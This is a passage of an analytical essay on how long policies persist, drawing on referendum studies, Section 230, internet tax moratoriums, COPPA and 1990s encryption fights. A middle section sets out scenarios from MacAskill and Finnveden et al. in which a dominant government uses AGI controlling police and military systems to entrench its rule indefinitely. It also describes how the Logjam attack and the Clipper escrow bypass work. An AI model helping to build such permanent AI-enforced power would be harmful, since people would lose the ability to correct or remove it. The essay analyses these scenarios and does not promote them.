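Inattention alone could produce results like his, even if no individual law gets harder to repeal as it ages. Suppose that 45% of policies never come up again, that each of the rest has a one in ten chance every year of going back to the voters, and that every new vote is a coin toss. A narrow win then raises the chance that the policy is in force by 64 percentage points after ten years, 52 after 20, 46 after 40 and 45 after 100. The effect levels off because nearly all the policies that can come up again have had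 new votes by year 40, and what remains comes from those that never do.

Some of Freitas-Groff's other results also favor his account. If organized beneficiaries were the main cause, one would expect policies that directly affect many people to last especially well. They lasted less well, as did policies that had received a lot of news coverage before the campaign. States that require a supermajority to pass a referendum had roughly the same persistence as other states, which suggests that veto points matter less than Pierson thought, though the estimates are noisy. And fading attention explains why a narrow defeat lasts, whereas a program that never started has no beneficiaries to defend it. (Pierson could reply that people also come to rely on the absence of a rule. A business may move to a state because it has no income tax.)

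Still, the two explanations are compatible. Policy feedback can work without changing voters' minds, since it may be enough that a few firms with large investments keep watching a law after everyone else has stopped. Washington's income tax doesn't fit the inattention explanation well either, because voters kept returning to the question and rejecting the tax. OPB reported that in 2026 the campaign to keep the new tax raised more than three times as much as the main campaign to repeal it, mostly thanks to labor unions. But the tax was only months old, so it can hardly have created the unions' strength. Inattention seems to be the better explanation for the average state policy, but feedback may matter more for laws that make companies or professions spend heavily on compliance.

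Freitas-Groff also found hints that policies are less durable when they are more negotiable, meaning that legislators can strengthen or weaken them instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Taxes are the clearest case. Similarly, bills that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. Washington's tax on very high incomes looks like an example, since it followed many defeats of broader proposals.

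The best-known AI rules attract a lot of news coverage, and a legislature can easily adjust them by raising a compute threshold, exempting small firms or delaying a deadline. They probably won't last as long as the average policy in the study. If a state rejects a reporting duty, a milder version may well pass a few years later. Obscure provisions could last much longer, such as a definition of "AI agent" that other statutes copy or a rule about what records a company has to keep. Many AI defaults are company practices rather than laws, and Freitas-Groff guesses that corporate policies persist less than public ones, though he calls this very uncertain.

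### Do the old rates apply to AI?

An income tax does roughly the same thing in 2026 as it would have in 1932, because people still have incomes. Few AI rules apply to something so stable. Within three years, for example, the federal government switched from using a compute threshold to using tests of hacking ability to choose which models to scrutinize. Freitas-Groff has suggested that how long a policy matters may depend more on technology than on politics.

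The size of this effect depends on how fast rules lose their relevance. If 5% of the AI rules in force became irrelevant each year, half would be irrelevant after 13 or 14 years. At 20% a year, that would take about three years. Suppose that passing a rule makes it 40 percentage points more likely to be on the books in 20 years. At the 5% rate, passing it would make it only about 14 points more likely to be both on the books and still relevant. Nobody has measured the rate for AI rules, and it surely differs between types of rules, such as a FLOP threshold and a principle of liability.

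Rapid change could also keep bringing AI policy back to public attention, giving legislators more chances to revise it. But if companies adopt AI quickly, reliance on the first rules will grow quickly too. It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger.

Some writers on the long-term future expect institutions to endure rather than become obsolete. *AGI and Lock-in*, the source of the probability-based definition of lock-in, considers whether institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that equals humans at every task) could last far longer than any have so far. It argues that past regimes fell for reasons that need not continue: foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, new technology that favored new values, and rebellion. An institution with overwhelming power and AI staff might face none of these threats. However, it is disputed how much leaders'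 deaths have mattered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging.

William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a dominant government might use AGI to preserve a constitution. The government would train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and give that AGI control over the AI systems and robots that do police and military work. It would keep copies of the AGI's weights in several places so that no single accident could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could start up the original version and ask whether they were still faithful to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. Two countries could also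 enforce a treaty this way if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do.

According to the theories above, such an arrangement would remove most of the ordinary routes to change. The system would keep enforcing the rules even if people stopped paying attention. Conversion would be difficult because officials could not quietly reinterpret the text. Drift would still be possible if the world changed in ways the constitution did not cover, but the original AGI could rule on new situations.

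*AGI and Lock-in* deals mainly with what would be feasible and much less with what is likely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that digital error correction could preserve a detailed statement of values almost indefinitely, and that a dominant institution could protect itself from disruption. They are less certain that people could build AI that reliably pursues the intended values and keeps doing so as it learns. They suggest safeguards, such as having many copies vote on hard decisions, but admit that they cannot rule out every source of change. Their argument also requires one institution to have most of the world's military and economic power behind it, or at least a stable balance between several institutions.

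MacAskill argues that a government could secure its power in stages, using 10 secure years to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If each period carried a 10% risk, a government would have a 59% chance of getting through the first five periods, or 310 years, and a 35% chance of getting through ten, or about 10,000 years. Its chance of lasting forever would be zero. But if the risk started at 10% and halved each period, its chance of lasting forever would be about 81%. MacAskill gives reasons to expect the risk to fall, including better forecasting and fewer disruptive inventions once people have discovered most of what there is to discover. Nobody can estimate how fast it would fall.

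No government has yet given an AI system this kind of authority, so legislatures and courts can still change any AI rule in the ordinary way. But MacAskill points out that the American founders' values, which have lasted about 250 years in modified form, could last far longer if the United States later built AI-enforced institutions around them. In 2025 he cited a forecast that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. A law passed in 2026 would have to last about 19 years to be in force in 2045, and most of the narrow winners in Freitas-Groff's sample lasted that long, though someone would still have to decide that the law was worth making permanent.

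## What became of the 1990s laws on liability, speech, tax and children

Freitas-Groff studied close referendums on every kind of state policy. The internet laws of the 1990s are a far smaller sample, but they have more in common with AI rules because lawmakers wrote them for a technology that most voters had never used. Some of these laws also started out much alike but had very different outcomes, which makes it easier to see what caused the differences.

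### Section 230 and the indecency ban

On 8 February 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a telecommunications law that contained the Communications Decency Act. Congress was worried about children finding pornography online, and its negotiators kept both the Senate's remedy and the House's. The Senate's made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly send indecent material to a minor or display patently offensive material where minors could see it. The House's, Section 230, shielded online services from some lawsuits so that they would be willing to filter content themselves.

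Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York decision that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's message accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. The judge reasoned that Prodigy resembled a publisher because it screened some posts. CompuServe, which screened nothing, had won a similar case in 1991. The two decisions gave companies a reason not to moderate at all, according to *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Companies are still responsible for content they develop themselves, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) points out.

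That wording left unclear whether an online service became liable for defamatory material once somebody complained about it. Under older law, a bookshop was liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or should have known what was in it.

In November 1997, in *Zeran v. AOL*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL, then a leading online service, even after it had received a complaint. The judges reasoned that a service facing liability after every complaint would simply delete whatever people complained about. The case began days after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, when someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. The advertisements gave the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. He received death threats, and at one point an abusive call came about every two minutes. AOL removed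 the first advertisement, but others appeared, and Zeran sued AOL for acting too slowly.

Congress had not clearly written this into the statute, though it could have. Other courts still followed *Zeran* for more than two decades, much as Hathaway's account of precedent would predict. Companies built review sites, video sites and social networks on the assumption that millions of people could publish without anyone checking their posts first.

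The European Union chose a narrower safe harbor in 2000, under which a host loses protection if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly. The EU kept this rule in the Digital Services Act of 2022.

The indecency ban had failed by then. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others sued on the day Clinton signed it, and a federal judge blocked part of it a week later. In June 1997, in *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban because its terms were vague and, in trying to protect children, it would have suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. The justices also relied on the fact that most websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age.

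Within two years of the signing, the courts had struck down the ban, and Section 230 was probably stronger than its sponsors had expected. This happened partly because the lawsuit came so quickly that no company had time to invest in complying with the ban. But the courts would probably have struck it down in 2000 too, since its main defect was constitutional, and the companies that might have fought to keep it opposed it anyway.

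A constitutional ruling should be harder to reverse than a statute, because Congress can't override it with an ordinary law. Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower act aimed at commercial websites. Courts blocked that act too, and it had never been enforced when the government's last appeal failed in 2009.

*Reno* was vulnerable to changes in technology, however. In a separate opinion, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor compared an online age limit to a zoning rule that keeps adult shops in one part of town. She thought such a limit could be constitutional if websites could reliably let adults in and keep children out, which they could not do in 1997.

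In June 2025, 28 years after *Reno*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law of that kind in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The law requires a commercial website to check that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The six justices in the majority distinguished *Reno* rather than overruling it, reasoning that Texas was restricting only material that minors had no right to see, and that adults could still view it after proving their age. They also described how much the internet had changed. The three dissenters would have applied the stricter test from the Court's earlier cases. More than 20 other states had similar laws by then.

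Congress still cannot revive the 1996 ban, but website owners can no longer safely assume, as many inferred from *Reno*, that they need not ask visitors for proof of age. The Court has since let Texas enforce a law that requires app stores to block downloads by minors without parental consent, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*. That order applies only while the lawsuit continues.

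### How courts narrowed Section 230

Many members of Congress have opposed Section 230, but they have changed it very little. Their one substantial success was FOSTA, a 2018 law that removed Section 230's protection against state prosecutions and certain federal civil suits over sex trafficking. It passed by 97 votes to 2 in the Senate and 388 to 25 in the House, after a court dismissed a lawsuit by women who, as minors, had been advertised by traffickers on the classified site Backpage. Craigslist closed its personal ads section within days of the Senate vote because it did not want to risk the rest of its business.

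Legislators have kept proposing broader changes. Lawfare counted ten attempts to rewrite or abolish Section 230 within months of the new Congress beginning in January 2025. That December, five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal the law two years after enactment. The Commerce Committee had still not considered the bill when the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley, New Mexico Attorney General Demand Action to Protect Children Online* appeared in 2026. A House bill would end the immunity sooner, on 31 December 2026, but the Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* lists no action on it since its introduction. Bills not passed by early January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse.

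The law has survived despite its many critics in both parties, partly because those critics want different things. Many Democrats think platforms leave up too much harmful material, while many Republicans think they remove too much political speech, so a bill that satisfies one side tends to lose the other. Sex trafficking was an exception because almost nobody in either party wanted to protect Backpage.

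Plaintiffs found another route by suing over how a platform works instead of what its users post. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snapchat's owner over a feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car crash at over 100 miles an hour. Their complaint was about the feature, so it did not treat the company as the publisher of anyone's message.

Thousands of suits now make this kind of argument about social media and children. In March 2026, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had harmed a child through the design of their platforms (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Meta argued that Section 230 barred the Los Angeles claim because the plaintiff had become addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media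 Addiction Verdict*). The judge let the $6 million verdict stand (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*).

Meta's argument has some merit, because an endless feed is hard to stop reading only if it has content, and that content comes mostly from other users. Courts have to decide for each feature whether a claim is about design or publishing, and they will not always agree. MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported that in August Meta asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada decision that let similar claims go ahead.

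In the same month the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 provides only a defense to liability, not immunity from suit, which would be a right to avoid trial altogether. Meta had wanted to appeal immediately against rulings that Section 230 did not block some of the claims, but it needed that immunity to do so. A company that loses a Section 230 argument must therefore wait until the case ends to appeal, unless the judges grant special permission.

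Meta argued that it had a right to avoid trial because, under the statute, "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The judges found that this wording was not in the original House text and was added during negotiations between the House and Senate. The negotiators described their changes as minor in their report, and the judges thought it would be surprising if minor changes had created such a right. A drafting detail that few people probably noticed in 1996 thus helped decide a dispute worth billions of dollars thirty years later.

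Section 230's defenders regard this as a serious loss. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that Meta can afford long lawsuits but smaller services can't, and that they will delete more user speech to avoid them. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, consider early dismissal the law's main benefit and say the courts have steadily weakened it. The defenders may be overstating the loss, because the trial judge in the same litigation called Section 230 "a fairly significant limitation" on the claims and dismissed parts of them, and a company can still ask for dismissal at the start of a case.

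On 26 August 2026, eight days after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, as PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported. It is unclear how much the Ninth Circuit's ruling contributed to the settlement, because Meta also faced claims under consumer protection and privacy laws.

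The text of Section 230 has barely changed since 1996, but a platform's lawyer would describe its protection quite differently today than in 2010. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, this is closer to conversion than to repeal. Judges created much of the immunity's breadth in *Zeran* and can narrow it somewhat without Congress or the president. They have not yet settled how far it covers text that an AI system writes.

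### Two moratoriums from 1998

In 1998 Congress and trade ministers each adopted a temporary ban on taxing the internet. Congress later made its ban permanent, but the trade ministers' ban expired.

For three years from 1 October 1998, the Internet Tax Freedom Act barred American states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access, such as sales tax on a household's monthly internet bill. The Act also prohibited taxes that treated an online purchase worse than the same purchase in a shop. A grandfather clause let 13 states keep the access taxes they already had.

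According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016), Congress extended the moratorium eight times. The moratorium lapsed for about a year after the 2001 extension ran out on 1 November 2003, because Congress did not pass the next one until late 2004. Five of the eight extensions came in 2014 and 2015, mostly in spending bills needed to keep the government open, and one lasted 11 days. In February 2016 Congress made the moratorium permanent in a trade enforcement law.

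The states had reason to object. One estimate put their potential loss at up to $6.5 billion a year, assuming that every state and city would otherwise apply its sales tax to internet access. But only seven states were still collecting such a tax when Congress made the ban permanent, and they raised about $563 million a year, less than a tenth of that amount. Few officials will fight hard for revenue that has never been in a budget, and the other states had no other revenue to lose from the ban.

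Congress also made it harder to return to taxing internet access. In 2007 it withdrew the grandfather protection from states that had voluntarily repealed their access taxes, so a state that tried dropping its tax could not restore it. The permanent law then let the remaining states collect their taxes until 30 June 2020, after which no state treasury relied on that revenue.

The other moratorium came from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members agreed in May 1998 to continue their practice of not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films or software. This was a political promise that members could not enforce through the WTO's dispute settlement system, and they had to renew it at ministerial conferences, which take place roughly every two years (Jose 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*).

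The moratorium on customs duties lapsed in 1999 when the Seattle conference collapsed, and ministers restored it at Doha in 2001. It lapsed again after the Cancún conference failed in 2003 and returned in August 2004. Both times it lapsed mainly because members could not agree on other subjects in the same package.

The moratorium later became controversial. In 1998 few products crossed borders electronically, so the promise cost little. As films, music and software moved online, several developing countries began to consider the tariffs they were giving up and the local digital industries they might want to protect. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal. They gave way in the last days of the conference, but the decision included an expiry date. The next decision, in 2024, set the moratorium to end at the following conference or on 31 March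 2026, whichever came first.

When ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, both sides in the final dispute wanted to extend the moratorium. The United States had wanted a permanent ban but came down to nearly five years. India and South Africa had stopped insisting on expiry. Brazil and Türkiye would accept only the usual two years. The moratorium ended because the members could not agree on the length of an extension.

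The moratorium had not been restored as of the autumn. Türkiye said in May that it would not block a temporary extension, but a General Council meeting on 5 and 6 October ended without decisions on the moratorium or any other substantive matter, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Smaller groups have gone ahead on their own. On 28 March, 67 members announced interim arrangements for an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, under which they promise each other permanent duty-free treatment. A declaration by 23 members took effect on 8 May. Both cover the content of a transmission as well as the data that carries it, whereas the 1998 promise left open whether content was covered.

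The larger agreement also needs unanimity for the formal WTO recognition its supporters want, and other members have blocked it. In July the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's status, as Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States criticized the WTO's director-general for agreeing even to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who keeps the signed documents, while the European Union defended her.

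The two moratoriums differed mainly in who had to agree to renew them. Extending the American one took an ordinary act of Congress, and the state governments that lost revenue had no vote. At the WTO, any government that might have collected a duty could block renewal. The WTO has more than 160 members. If each of 160 members were 99% likely to agree to a renewal, independently of the others, all of them would agree only one time in five. Governments do not decide independently, and a small country rarely blocks a decision by itself, but the calculation shows that even a small chance of refusal by each member can make renewal unlikely.

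The need for consensus also meant that a country that didn't care much about duties on downloads could threaten to withhold its agreement to the moratorium to get something else. The American tax ban was easier to extend, because a member of Congress who disliked it would have had to vote against funding the government to stop it.

Veto points, where people can block a decision by refusing consent, therefore preserved one rule and ended the other. They make a permanent law harder to repeal and an expiring law harder to renew. Pierson's argument that veto points make policies last applies only to permanent laws, and anyone drafting an end date has to consider both effects.

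The end of the WTO promise may matter less in practice than this suggests. Jose does not expect countries to begin charging duties right away, because customs officers have no easy way to value a download or even to notice it. No member charged such duties while the promise was in force, and Jose thinks these practical difficulties were probably a bigger reason than the promise itself. Countries could therefore continue not to charge duties, at least until someone finds an easy way to collect them.

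### The physical-presence rule for sales tax

Early online shops operated under a tax rule made for paper catalogs. In *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), a case about a mail-order seller of office supplies, the Supreme Court held that a state could make a retailer collect tax on sales to the state's residents only if the retailer had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. Customers of other retailers were supposed to pay the tax themselves, but the Congressional Research Service notes that few did.

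The Court had first adopted this rule in 1967. It kept the rule in 1992, partly because the mail-order industry had come to rely on it, and added that Congress was free to change it. Online retail then made the exemption far more valuable. A website several states away did not have to add the tax that a local shop had to charge.

The states and the physical retailers lobbied Congress for a new rule. In 2013 the Senate passed one by 69 votes to 27, but the House never voted on it. In 2016 South Dakota's legislators passed a law that openly contradicted *Quill*, so that the Supreme Court would have a reason to reconsider the rule. To make the case easier to win, they applied the law only to sellers with more than $100,000 of sales or 200 transactions a year in the state, and exempted past sales.

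In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018) the Court overturned the physical-presence rule by five votes to four. The majority cited estimates that the rule was costing the states between $8 billion and $33 billion a year. All nine justices thought the Court had been wrong in 1967, but the four dissenters would have kept the rule and left any change to Congress because so much commerce had developed under it.

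By then, sellers relied on the old rule less than it seemed. Amazon had once chosen warehouse locations partly to avoid collecting sales tax. But customers wanted faster delivery, which required warehouses in more places, and by 2017 Amazon was collecting tax in every state with a general sales tax. Software had made it easier to calculate the tax due in thousands of local districts. The sellers that still benefited were smaller and had more trouble defending an advantage that local competitors lacked. By January 2023, every state with a statewide sales tax had adopted a rule like South Dakota's.

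The rule lasted 26 years after *Quill*, but it rested mainly on a precedent that Congress could not agree to replace, so five justices could end it without anyone else's consent. The states had revenue at stake and the administrative systems to act quickly once it was gone.

### Why 13 became the sign-up age

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in October 1998, the same month as the tax moratorium. The law requires websites to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. This applies to sites aimed at children and to other sites that actually know a user is under 13.

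The age limit of 13 was a political compromise. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, recommended parental consent for children aged 12 and under, since younger children are less able to understand what they are giving away. An early version of the bill also gave parents of older teenagers a right to know about data collection. Civil liberties groups objected that teenagers might be afraid to look for help with abuse or information about birth control. Online businesses also opposed a higher limit. Edward Markey, the law's main author in the House, later said he had wanted 16 and had accepted 13 as the best he could get.

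Nobody in this debate was choosing a minimum age for social networks, which barely existed, and COPPA does not forbid children under 13 to use a website. But obtaining and checking parents' consent is expensive, while asking for a date of birth and turning away anyone under 13 costs almost nothing. Facebook and most of its competitors did this, and because they used much the same terms everywhere, an American privacy threshold became the minimum age in countries whose legislatures had never discussed it. When the European Union wrote its own data protection law in 2016, it set the age of consent to data processing at 16 but let each country go as low as 13.

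This resembles the QWERTY story more than the other five cases do. A number that suited one narrow purpose became a convention, and each company that used it made it a more obvious choice for the next. Parents, schools and app stores got used to it, and no court or legislature had to defend it.

The convention was also weaker than it looked, because children could lie about their age. Meta bars children under 13, but some get around this by giving a false birth date (OPB, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, 2026). COPPA gives a general-audience site a reason not to check ages too closely, since its duty depends on whether it knows a user is under 13. In their case against Meta, the states claimed, among other things, that it had illegally collected data from children under 13, which Meta denied.

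Under the proposed settlement, Meta could no longer rely on the birth date a user types in. It would have to use "robust age assurance measures" to detect users under 18 and to find and remove those under 13, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Users under 18 would also have a default limit of two hours a day and be blocked between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift these restrictions. The settlement would keep 13 as the minimum age for joining but make 18 the age for unrestricted use. It still needed a court's approval when the states announced it.

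Other governments are changing the minimum age for joining social networks. Since December 2025, Australia has required the largest networks to keep people under 16 from having accounts. In the United States, the House passed the KIDS Act in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117. The bill would require platforms to adopt policies against specified harms to minors, give minors new privacy protections, and let states pass stricter laws. Several senators prefer their own tougher bill, and Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described the next step as unclear.

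Critics of these laws object more to age checks than to the age limit itself. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that the House bill would in practice push services to rely on driver's licenses, passports or face scans, because most could no longer just trust what users told them. Adults would have to prove their age too. If platforms build such systems, one of the main reasons the limit stayed at 13 will be gone. Raising the limit does little when a company only asks for a birth date, since children can lie about being 16 as easily as about being 13. Once a company checks ages, it can move the limit by changing a setting, although its age estimates will be wrong for some people close to the limit.

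## What became of the 1990s choices on encryption, tracking and addresses

Many separate groups, including browser makers, phone companies and web server operators, controlled other early internet choices. Changing one of those choices could require all of these groups to spend money.

Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, caused the fiercest disputes. During the 1990s the US government tried to keep its access to private communications by promoting a chip that gave it a copy of every key, limiting exports of strong encryption, and passing a law that made phone companies build wiretapping into their networks. Only the wiretapping law survives in roughly its original form.

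### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the government worried criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Officials persuaded AT&T to replace the device's cipher with one from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The White House announced the new system, the Clipper chip, in April 1993.

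Clipper used a new key for each call. At the start of the call, the phone sent a copy of that key, locked with a second key unique to the chip. Two agencies would each hold half of the chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. Police with a court order could get and combine the halves, unlock the key for the call and listen. Anyone without the chip's key faced a stronger cipher than AT&T's original one, with 80-bit keys instead of 56-bit. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there were about 17 million times as many to try.

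Nobody had to buy Clipper, but the government hoped its own purchases would help make it the standard. *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), a briefing the FBI's director sent to the White House, set out a plan to buy 9,000 of AT&T's devices for about $9 million. The government also offered to let companies export products with Clipper, while refusing permission to export most other strong encryption. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, this was the right time for a subsidy, because no rival had a large lead.

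The Clipper chip still failed. Only AT&T ever made a full product with it, and the device cost more than $1,000. The government was the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to Blaze's photo note *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) cites a March 1994 poll in which 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

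Blaze, who worked at AT&T's research laboratories, also found a way around the escrow. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the locked copy of the key passed a test, but the test relied on a 16-bit checksum. A caller could try fake copies until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts, and then use the NSA's strong cipher without the government being able to listen. The New York Times reported the discovery on its front page in 1994.

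Blaze doesn't think this flaw decided the matter. Ordinary software could increasingly encrypt messages at almost no cost, while Clipper required a special chip. Buyers would have paid more for a feature useful only to the police. The two technologies were probably too unequal for a subsidy to change the outcome, as it can when they are closely matched.

The government spent several more years promoting software versions of escrow, in which private companies would hold the keys. From late 1996 it let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop products with escrow, which officials now called key recovery. More than 50 companies joined an alliance to work on it. But the European Commission rejected the idea in 1997, and in September 1998 the White House stopped requiring companies to submit key recovery plans to get permission to export.

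Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen participants in the dispute for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, and concluded that the decisive factor was industry's argument that foreigners would not buy American products with escrowed keys. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told them that nobody had looked at this argument very closely. He suggested that companies could have stored the keys for products sold in Turkey, for example, in that country, under the control of its courts. The interviews took place more than 20 years later, and lobbyists have a reason to remember lobbying as important. Still, the explanation fits Clipper's poor sales in the United States, where buyers did not want escrow either.

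Clipper was easy to abandon because hardly anyone used it. The police also had less trouble without it than they had feared, at least at first. Blaze reports that in 2010 they encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and still got the evidence in all six. But after Apple and Google announced in 2014 that their phones would encrypt stored data by default, the FBI's director called for a new way to access it.

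### Export limits on strong encryption

American law originally treated encryption software as a weapon. Companies could sell it freely at home, but before late 1996 the State Department generally let them export only products with keys of up to 40 bits, which the NSA could break. Large companies such as Microsoft and Apple made a weaker version for foreign customers. Many smaller companies could not afford to make two versions, so their American customers got the weak one too.

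These limits could work only if strong encryption was hard to get abroad. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). People uploaded it only to American sites, but it spread around the world. US Customs investigated, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. By then nobody could have recalled the program, and the same is true of an AI model's weights once they are published.

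The export rules also applied differently to the same code in print and on disk. In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked whether he could send abroad a textbook on cryptography and a disk containing the program code printed in it. The State Department required a license only for the disk, even though a reader abroad could type in the code from the book.

Foreign companies were selling encryption too. A 1993 industry survey cited by Jarvis and Martin found 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. By June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or distributed encryption products, which were on average about as good as American ones. Estimates of what the limits would cost American companies ranged from $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. So wide a range suggests that nobody knew the true cost, but the companies clearly had more to lose each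 year as online trade grew.

The government gave way in stages, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes in detail:

| Date | What American companies could generally export |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Keys of up to 40 bits, with exceptions for banks and some others |
| From late 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company promised to develop key recovery |
| From late 1998 | 56-bit keys without key recovery, and stronger ones for banks, insurers and some other buyers |
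| From January 2000 | Keys of any length for most non-government buyers after a technical review, except in seven countries |

Lawsuits added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and sued when the government would not let him. In 1996 a federal judge held for the first time that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech under the First Amendment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the same judge found the new export rules unconstitutional in August 1997. The Ninth Circuit agreed on 6 May 1999, and the White House announced the end of most limits four months later.

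Bernstein's lawsuit did not force the government to end the limits, because the appeals court's ruling had not taken effect and the government could have continued to fight it. Another judge had thrown out Karn's similar case. The people Jarvis and Martin interviewed disagree about how much the courts mattered to the related decision to give up on key escrow. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, called the rulings the main driver. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the White House's work on encryption, said that the policy papers sent to the president never mentioned them.

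A bill to lift most of the export limits on encryption eventually had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority, but never became law. The administration could ease the limits without Congress because they were regulations under broad export laws. For the same reason, a later president could have restored many of them without a vote, just as Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

No president has reimposed general limits on exporting strong encryption, and doing so now would be very expensive. Online banks, shops and medical services have used strong encryption for decades, and a new American limit would send them to foreign suppliers. The government still controls some encryption exports, such as those to countries under sanctions. But because so many services rely on strong encryption, the general freedom to export it is much harder to reverse than its legal form suggests.

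### Export-grade ciphers fifteen years later

In the 1990s, engineers added deliberately weak "export-grade" ciphers to the protocol that encrypts web traffic, now called TLS, so that American servers could communicate with browsers sold abroad, whose encryption was weaker because of the export limits. There was little need for these ciphers after 2000, but many servers continued to accept them.

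On 3 March 2015 researchers announced the FREAK attack, which used this leftover code to read or alter supposedly secure traffic. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, first published a few months later (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), described a second attack, Logjam. Both attacks exploited the way a browser and a server agree on a cipher.

In Logjam, the attacker sits between the browser and the server, for example by controlling a Wi-Fi network. The browser sends a list of the ciphers it can use, and the attacker replaces the list with a request for an export-grade cipher. The server replies with weak settings and signs them. The signature does not cover the name of the cipher, so the attacker can relabel the reply as a strong cipher, and the browser accepts it. The attacker must still work out the secret key, but the weak settings make this feasible.

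The attack also took less computing than one might expect, because most servers shared the same settings. Of the vulnerable popular websites, 92% used one of two 512-bit prime numbers. After about a week of computing on each prime, Adrian and colleagues could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. In March 2015 they scanned 539,000 popular sites that offered encryption and found that 8.4%, or about 45,000, still accepted the export-grade cipher that Logjam needed.

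FREAK affected more servers. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable on the day of the announcement and 6.5% about a week later. Among the million most popular domains, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%, so the larger drop overall may have come from a few operators who each ran many servers.

This leftover code was not locked in under the cost-based definition, since most operators could switch off the old ciphers with a small change to a configuration file. Operators had no reason to think about the ciphers, much as voters and legislators forget about most of the state policies in Freitas-Groff's study. The risk also fell mainly on visitors to the affected sites, which included the NSA's, and visitors couldn't see which ciphers a server accepted.

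The Commerce Department could lift the export limits on encryption for everyone at once, but nobody was responsible for removing export-grade ciphers from every server. In 2016 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, deleted those ciphers from new versions, though operators still had to install the update.

### Wiretap access in telephone networks

In October 1994, while Clipper was failing, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Digital equipment was replacing the telephone lines that police had tapped easily, and the FBI feared losing access. CALEA requires phone companies to design their networks so that they can intercept a particular customer's calls, record whom the customer calls, and give both to the authorities when a court orders it.

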